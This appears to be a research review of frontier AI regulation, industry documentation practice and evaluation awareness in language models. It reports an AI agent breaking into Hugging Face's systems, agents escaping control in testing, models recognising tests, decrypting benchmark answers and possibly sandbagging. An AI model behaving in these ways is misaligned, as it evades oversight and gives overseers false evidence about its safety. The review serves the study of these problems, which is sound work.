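Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A model card or system card that contains the required information is enough, so SB 53 has turned the card into a legal document. For a smaller developer, the required information is:

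- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

These items include no test results, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The developer must publish the report before or at release, and the law counts a model as released once third parties can use it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out in 2026 and was large enough to qualify, publishing its report several weeks after release would have broken the law.

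SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition would not cover the travel insurer's assistant wrongly refusing 10,000 claims. A report can therefore satisfy SB 53 without giving the insurer any evidence about how well the model answers customers' questions.

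The law also requires some evidence from after release. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The insurer will learn from the summary how many incidents there were, but probably not whether its own model caused one. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

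Few events count as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Most of the categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law didn't apply when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to settle for a narrow law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

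Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to be liable, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The threshold of 10^26 operations is another weakness, because a developer that trains models more efficiently can reach the same capability with less computing power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

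### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act requires more evidence, both before and after release. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models the information they need. That information could help the travel insurer more than a report on catastrophic risk would. Stricter safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

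A code of practice explains how to meet those safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists the risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not include harmful manipulation. Under the code's minimum conditions for testing, a developer should engage independent outside evaluators for a new frontier model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and access. The code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release.

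The company records the results in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, and may have to update the report after release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to an update if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception makes sense for risks that depend mainly on what a model can do, but less so for manipulation, where OpenAI itself argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

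The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

Suppose a traveller died after the insurer's assistant wrongly told a hospital that the policy didn't cover an operation. The EU code might require the model's developer to report the death, but SB 53 probably wouldn't, because nobody lost control of the model and one death doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. European regulators could therefore learn about harm from ordinary use if the insurer tells the developer. The code requires developers to make it easier for customers like the insurer to report incidents.

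Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. Like California's law, it will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but it will give them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

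Kodama and Chen wrote that the framework New York requires must be more detailed than California's, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports identical. The accounts probably differ because Kodama and Chen wrote two months before Hochul signed the amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. A more lasting difference between the laws is that New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to the law firms.

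In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare that October, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

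The pledges and laws compare as follows.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence from before release | Evidence from after release | Who sets the detailed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Voluntary | Safety tests, limitations, risk assessments | Flaws that outsiders report (White House) | Mostly the company, because the wording is broad |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summary of risk assessments, from large developers | Critical safety incidents | The company |
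| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Model report, outside evaluations | Serious incidents, monitoring, updates to the model report | The company, above minimums in the code |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The company, subject to any rules from the new office |

### OpenAI and the Midas Project

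The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both accusations depend on what OpenAI had promised in its own documents.

The first dispute began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the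 same document in which it reported that the model had met the rule.

The company also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first on benchmarks for autonomous tasks. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

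The second dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. It describes risk tiers from 1 to 3. For loss of control, for example, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted, while a tier 3 model can work autonomously for long periods and hide its actions from monitors. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without assigning them tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the three models' system cards did not mention the tiers.

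OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. Its system cards did contain ratings under the older Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI a partial defence. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but did not expressly promise to publish the tiers. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did so for these models, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results, and it is hard to see how a summary could leave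 out the tier.

The Midas Project's argument about loss of control is stronger. A reader can roughly translate a Critical rating for cybersecurity into a tier, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 treats a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that other safety tests in its system cards cover the same danger, but it would have to explain why a reader can't find the assessment that its framework describes. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project about all three releases and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

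In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened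 its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

The court has not yet tested these allegations. The older laws let California seek much more than SB 53's $1 million per violation, and act on what a system did without showing that the company broke a promise in its framework.

### When a company writes its own standard

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. There are good reasons for such a law. Legislators can't know which tests will be most informative in two years, and a company can update its framework faster than a state can amend a statute. A binding promise is also better than the 2023 pledges, which Google could break without legal penalty. SB 53 also protects staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, which matters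 because outsiders could rarely tell that a company had skipped a step in its own procedure.

The disadvantage is that every specific promise adds to a company's legal risk. OpenAI faced a complaint about missing tiers because it had described tiers. A competitor that promised only to "consider appropriate assessments" would have been much harder to accuse. Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases in companies' frameworks even before SB 53 took effect, and the threat of penalties gives lawyers a reason to add more. A company can also weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep. Under SB 53 it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

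Standards that companies write for themselves are also hard to compare. If two developers both comply with SB 53, the travel insurer knows only that each did what it said it would do. One may have brought in outside experts for a month while the other ran a few automated tests. The European code reduces this problem by setting minimum conditions for evaluators, though it still lets developers decide much of what is "appropriate". New York's new office could go further by specifying what a risk assessment must contain, if its rulemaking powers allow this and it chooses to use them.

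## How the documents are written and used: interviews, surveys and experiments

Laws such as California's SB 53 can require a company to follow its written review procedure, but outsiders still can't see whether staff had time to do the review properly or whether anyone acted on the results. To find out, researchers have interviewed people who test AI products and people who write or read the documents about them. A few have also run experiments with writers and readers. Interviewees repeatedly describe reviewers who can find problems but can't make product teams fix them. The experiments found modest benefits from better tools and clearer reports, but the tasks were small and no launch depended on them.

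### Routine work with low priority

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, and only two included a controlled experiment.

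In the early studies, staff who looked for bias mostly did so on their own initiative. Madaio and colleagues, who designed fairness checklists with practitioners in 2020, heard of developers who had discovered biases "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist staff, standard tests and required documents. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, by which time they had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different samples, though it still relies on what the participants perceived.

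*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) illustrates how specialised the work can now be. Its second study included four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One maintained the rules for red-teaming, another ran safety tests before release and tracked the findings, and a third rated the severity of reported failures against company policy. At a company organised like this, whoever writes the model card probably has to collect its contents from several colleagues.

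Many studies from before 2023 found that teams kept no documentation of this kind, because they saw little reason to and nobody rewarded them for it. In some companies, good documentation of continuing tests now counts towards an employee's performance targets. But Deng and colleagues also found that teams in the same company use different standards, that it is often unclear who is responsible for a document, and that staff struggle to keep documents current when models change quickly.

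More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work less priority than building and releasing products. This complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Participants in two studies, by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), said that short deadlines had reduced their tests for bias to superficial checks. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, the danger Michael Power described in other kinds of audit. Start-ups had even less time and money for the work than large companies.

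The figure of 120 papers does not measure how many companies neglect this work. Researchers often recruit people who specialise in it, and specialists in almost any field think their work deserves more resources. But many kinds of staff have made this complaint over six years, and it is consistent with what product managers and executives reward.

### Working towards a launch date

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how these priorities affect a review. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the ethics staff found product teams friendly and willing to help, but difficulties began when a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would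 back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's product.

Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it. Suppose the developer of the travel insurer's assistant learns a month before launch that it gives worse answers in Portuguese. The company could collect more Portuguese conversations and retrain the model, which might take longer than a month, or add a warning to the chat window in a day. Several participants thought that most of the friction would disappear if teams asked for a review while still designing the product. Microsoft's 2022 Standard formally required teams to complete an impact assessment before development began.

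Performance targets create a second kind of pressure, because companies reward teams for measurable results such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefits of an ethics review are hard to measure. One participant had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he did not think he ever saw strong enough evidence. Other ethics workers recommended tools that measure how well a model performs for different groups, and engineers asked them whether a pass was 80% or 85%. Often nobody could answer, because neither the law nor the company had set a threshold.

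Frequent reorganisations made things worse, since ethics staff relied heavily on personal contacts. The intern had three managers in three months. Another participant, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, started the AI ethics work at his company and left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel its launch. He did not think he was senior enough for that, and he had no protection if it went badly.

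The researchers also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He explained that each team had its own standards, that the company reviewed its launches, and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The launch reviews may have missed the bias, or they may have found it and he never heard. Either way, he took the existence of a review as evidence that the products were fine.

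### Whether a review changes the product

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked specifically about effects on products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies. Half the participants worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to businesses.

At the more experienced companies, product teams had to submit risk assessments, test results and comparisons with benchmarks, and named people had to approve each stage of the release. Participants said senior leaders read these documents closely, questioned results that looked cherry-picked and asked how teams had chosen their criteria. Reviewers could require some changes before release and leave slower ones for a later version. These accounts are some of the best evidence that people inside companies read the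 documents and sometimes act on them.

But the reviewers rarely made the final decision. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled the instructions on joining a high-priority project: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." At the launch of a generative AI product, an ethics team worried most about certain sensitive requests and answers, which it wanted to block because people might misuse them. The product team considered the ability to handle such requests a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

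Participants had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem doesn't conflict with anyone's goals. Two said that people inside the company knew before a product's release about problems that later dominated the news, but that nobody had made fixing them a priority. In such a case, the tests correctly predicted how the system would behave in use, but the company launched it anyway. A reader who saw only that the product had passed its review would have been misled.

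Reviewers also had trouble getting access to the right system. One participant said that product teams had not given the ethics staff an API that matched what users would experience, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the product's output. If they had tested only what the teams gave them, they would have evaluated a different system from the one released.

These accounts agree with earlier research. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, Rakova and colleagues found two main obstacles in 2021: companies held no one accountable for decisions, and they chose projects haphazardly, in reaction to events. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. One such recommendation is enough for an auditor to be counted in the 80%, so the figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations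 that organisations ignore.

Some of the ethics staff thought product managers should make the final decision. A manager has to weigh the risks against the product's benefits and cost, and an ethics specialist may know little about either. Others defended releasing a product as an experiment, because some problems appear only when people start using it. These arguments are reasonable, and an overruled reviewer may be wrong. But a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is poorly placed to judge whether a delay is worthwhile.

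Mentioning the law was the most effective way to win an argument. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, executives could not stop it, however much they disagreed. Product teams also listened when a change would improve the product, or when bad publicity had already started. Another participant said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and there was no legal risk. Deng and colleagues report the same pattern across many studies, and add that teams took more interest in explaining their models when customers asked for explanations.

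However, legal pressure can also take staff away from helping users. One participant had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to compliance work, and felt that the team now served regulators instead of the people using the product. A law like SB 53 will therefore probably get companies to do what it requires, but it may draw staff away from work on harms it doesn't cover, such as wrongly refused insurance claims.

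### Who writes the documents, and how

Writing a model card requires knowing how the model works. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had tried to compile records of the models their companies were already using. They found that documents were missing or incomplete, and in some cases the original developers had left and nobody understood the whole model. The companies had to survey the models' current owners to find out what they had.

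Developers often copy the risk text in public model cards from other cards. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024. About 64,000 of them, or 14%, mentioned risks, and 96% of those used text identical to that of another card, leaving only 2,672 with distinct text about risks. Some copying is sensible, because a developer who slightly modifies an existing model inherits most of its faults. But copied text can't include results from tests of the modified model, and readers may not realise that nobody tested it.

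A checklist can make authors think about questions they would otherwise skip. Deng and colleagues say that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work at the time of the 2020 study. When Madaio and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, they found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items and fitting them into their existing tools. The effort they put into adapting the checklists suggests that they were using them. But a team could also remove awkward questions while rewriting a checklist, so an auditor would want to compare the team's version with the original.

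Authors may also misunderstand what they report. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. With enough measures, a model will probably look good on some of them, so a long table of fairness results in a model card is weak evidence that the card's author knew which measures mattered for the intended use.

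### Lawyers and campaigners as readers

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova held one-hour sessions between July and October 2023 with 19 people who advised on AI policy from outside the companies. Thirteen came from civil society organisations and six from law or regulation, and 16 of the 19 were in the United States. Each participant first described what an ideal document would tell them, then thought aloud while reading a completed example of a real format, such as a Google model card, a Microsoft Transparency Note or a Meta system card.

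The participants thought such documents were worth having, but saw four barriers to their usefulness:

- Companies treat the people who use AI products as a secondary audience.
- Companies choose to document models that make them look good, rather than the most dangerous ones.
- Everyone relies too much on transparency to bring about change.
- The documents shift responsibility for safe use from the company to the user.

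OpenAI's card for its child-abuse classifier illustrates the concern about transparency. The card reports a lower detection rate for images tagged as showing Black people. A civil rights group can use that rate to put pressure on OpenAI, but it can't make the company improve it. Publishing the rate also doesn't directly help a child whose image the classifier misses.

The worry about shifting responsibility applies to any card that lists unsupported uses or, like GPT-2's, leaves deployers to study the model's biases. Whether shifting responsibility is fair depends on who can do the work better, since a deployer such as a travel insurer knows its customers but can't retrain the model.

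SB 53 requires a report on every new frontier model, so part of the criticism about selective documentation no longer applies to the largest developers. The law doesn't cover smaller models or most ordinary products, including many used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview.

Kawakami and colleagues recruited people whose job is to protect the public from harmful AI, so their participants were likely to be critical of companies. The lead author did the work while at Microsoft, whose documents were among the examples, which might have made some participants more polite. But a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), summarised by Deng and colleagues, supports the participants' view that companies and users want different things. It found that the American public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

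### A tool that prompts the author

If authors neglect parts of a card because they write it at the last minute, reminding them earlier might help. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML to give such reminders. It works inside a computational notebook, a file where data scientists write and run code and keep notes. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card, and pointing at a section's title shows what belongs there. The tool warns of empty sections before the author exports the card. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

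Bhat and colleagues randomly divided 16 people with notebook experience into two groups of eight and told both groups about model cards. One group used DocML and the other used an ordinary notebook. Everyone received a notebook with an incomplete model card. The card disagreed with the code in three places, which the researchers did not point out. In the first task, participants chose one of two models and completed its card. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

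| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Errors in the card that participants corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| People who kept the card consistent with the notebook's notes in the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The three people who wrote about ethics mentioned sensitive information in the data, such as race, and one also discussed how the model might affect two groups. Most people without the tool wrote mainly about how they had trained and tested the model.

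With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance. If the tool had no effect and three of the 16 people were going to mention ethics anyway, there would be a 10% chance that all three were in the DocML group. The result is weaker still because a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. If that person counts as working without the tool, the comparison is two out of seven against one out of nine, and the probability of a difference at least that large in DocML's favour by chance alone is 40%.

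The consistency result is more convincing because DocML stores the card's text in the notebook, so people don't have to update two copies. But DocML did not help people notice when the card contradicted the code. Both groups missed more than half of the planted errors, even though DocML users could jump from a section to the relevant code. A complete and tidy card can still be wrong, and readers usually can't check it because they don't have access to the notebook.

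Bhat and colleagues accept that their study can't show whether the reminders would work in ordinary practice. Both groups had just learned about model cards, whereas a busy data scientist may not think of them for months. A reminder might make more difference in that situation, or people might learn to ignore it.

### A clearer report for the reader

Rao and colleagues tested whether a better description of risks changes what readers do. Crisan and colleagues had earlier studied interactive model cards, which let readers probe a model instead of only reading about it, and found that developers often considered the risk sections of ordinary cards vague. Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a system that writes a new risk section. It finds cards for similar models and reports of real incidents, and a language model uses them to list risks, matching each to possible uses and ways of reducing it.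 Risks that have already caused harm appear higher on the list.

The researchers first checked the content against popular cards that developers had written with some care. When the system drew on ten similar cards, it found 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched one of theirs. Rao and colleagues examined ten popular models by hand and judged most of the additional risks relevant. A later step removes some of the irrelevant ones. Still, a reader of such a report can't easily tell which risks somebody has observed in this model and which come from a similar model's card.

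In the first experiment, 50 developers imagined asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk sections of the original card for another. On a five-point scale, they rated RiskRAG higher than the original cards for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 vs. 3.08) and for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 vs. 3.40). Ratings for ease of understanding and relevance to the task did not differ significantly. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG.

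The second experiment measured decisions as well as opinions. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company. One task needed a model to describe photographs for web pages, and the other needed one to write subtitles for broadcasts. Participants chose a model from short descriptions, then read about a related incident along with either a RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original cards, and could then change their choice. Each participant did one task with a RiskRAG report and the other with the original risk sections.

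Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations. After reading RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks and argued better for their choice, and developers also named more ways to reduce the risks. Media professionals improved too, but not significantly. The scorers agreed closely with one another, though scorers from outside the research team would have been more convincing.

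RiskRAG had little effect on the choices themselves. After reading it, 82% of developers switched models, compared with 76% after reading the original cards, a difference of two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of three people. The high rates in both conditions are weak evidence that an ordinary card has a large influence, because participants also read about an incident at the same point, and the models were so similar that participants gave up nothing by switching.

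Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice after reading either kind of report. Their confidence dropped more with RiskRAG, but the difference between the two reports was not statistically significant. Lower confidence seems appropriate, because Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. That also means the experiment can't show whether readers made better choices. Testing that would require two models with a known difference in how they behave in use.

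### What people say and what they do in a test

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many of those who refused mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who did talk may have been unusually unhappy with their employers, or the worst experiences may be missing because the people who had them were afraid to speak or had signed an agreement when they left. Many of the interviews also took place during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when ethics staff had particular reason to worry about their jobs.

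Interviewees can explain why a team ignored a finding, but can't establish what the product would have been like without the review. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

Experiments avoid this problem by comparing groups that differ only in the tool or report they use. But the participants had no launch date, manager or bonus to consider. They could note in a 20-minute exercise that a model uses race without delaying a product, while at a company the same note might start a dispute with a colleague whose help the author will need later.

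The two kinds of research also examine different steps. A document changes how a system behaves in use only if somebody notices a problem, writes it down, gets the right person to read it and persuades that person to act. DocML and RiskRAG are meant to help with noticing, writing and reading. Ethics staff at large companies say they get stuck mostly at persuading people to act. If they are right, better documents will help outside readers, such as an insurer choosing between two models, more than they help the launch review.

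*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative in which independent experts interview leaders, developers and users, and examine the data, the model and the test results. The researchers tried this assessment on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each system. They also interviewed six specialists about the method. However, they carried out both trials themselves, and they do not claim to have shown that a better development process leads to better results.

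A company that reviews as many products as Microsoft does could test that claim. It could randomly assign half of its lower-risk projects to be reviewed during design and the other half shortly before launch. It could then compare how many recommendations the teams in each group carried out and how many serious faults users reported in the first six months after launch.

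## Experiments on whether models behave the same when tested

Even a launch review with enough time and authority can go wrong if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. It can make a risk assessment misleading even when every number is correct, because the results come from situations the model may recognise as tests.

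Suppose the travel insurer's assistant invents a policy clause in 0.1% of the conversations that it treats as tests and in 2% of those that it treats as real. If it recognises 95% of test conversations, the insurer will measure a rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 1.9%, which is nearly ten times the measured rate. Running a million more test conversations would only make the 0.2% estimate more precise.

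Test recognition also makes comparisons between models less reliable. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. If an older assistant with the same habits recognised only half the tests, it would have scored about 1.05%. The new one would look five times as safe, although customers would notice no difference.

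### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as usual. The results are biased only if the model's behaviour changes, but that is harder to measure than whether the model recognises or mentions the test.

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize a test. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from benchmarks and others from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

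By late 2025, models were also commenting on tests unprompted. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told Anthropic's safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

Williams and colleagues measured whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise tests and whether it commented on them in its written reasoning. To measure recognition, they had a separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classify it as a test or real use. They used other programs to search the reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks for behaviour its developers did not intend, and for "metagaming", reasoning about how people oversee or grade it. The tests included checks for scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals) and reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task).

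| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Recognition was almost perfect even for tests that the model rarely or never identified as alignment tests in its reasoning, so counting how often the reasoning mentions such tests can greatly underestimate a model's ability to recognise them. The copy that classified the transcripts relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

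But the copy was asked directly whether the transcript came from a test. GPT-5.2 may not have considered that question during the original task, so the first column measures an ability the model may not have used.

There is also evidence that models act on their recognition of a test. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way provides no evidence about the model's ability to search. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests too.

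### System cards in late 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator reviewed transcripts of automated safety tests, using tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice.

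Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might take more care, or it might take a risk because it assumes nothing real is at stake. Readers who know only the 43% can't tell whether to adjust the card's other results up or down, or by how much. In the insurer's example, they would know how often the assistant recognises a test but not the 0.1% and the 2%.

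OpenAI's cards raise the same difficulty. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had found awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. That percentage can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43%, because the two organisations used different tests and definitions.

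Mowshowitz concluded that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will probably always be aware of tests. The trend makes this plausible, though it rests on only two models. He also noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and worried, without direct evidence, that it might have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. OpenAI uses these tests to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are, so sandbagging would make a model look safer to release.

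Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the section on limitations, warning that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It added that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Changing the awareness

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it is aware of being tested, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. One way is to alter the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers compare the activity on text that looks like a test with the activity on ordinary conversation, identify the direction in which the numbers differ, and suppress that direction while the model responds.

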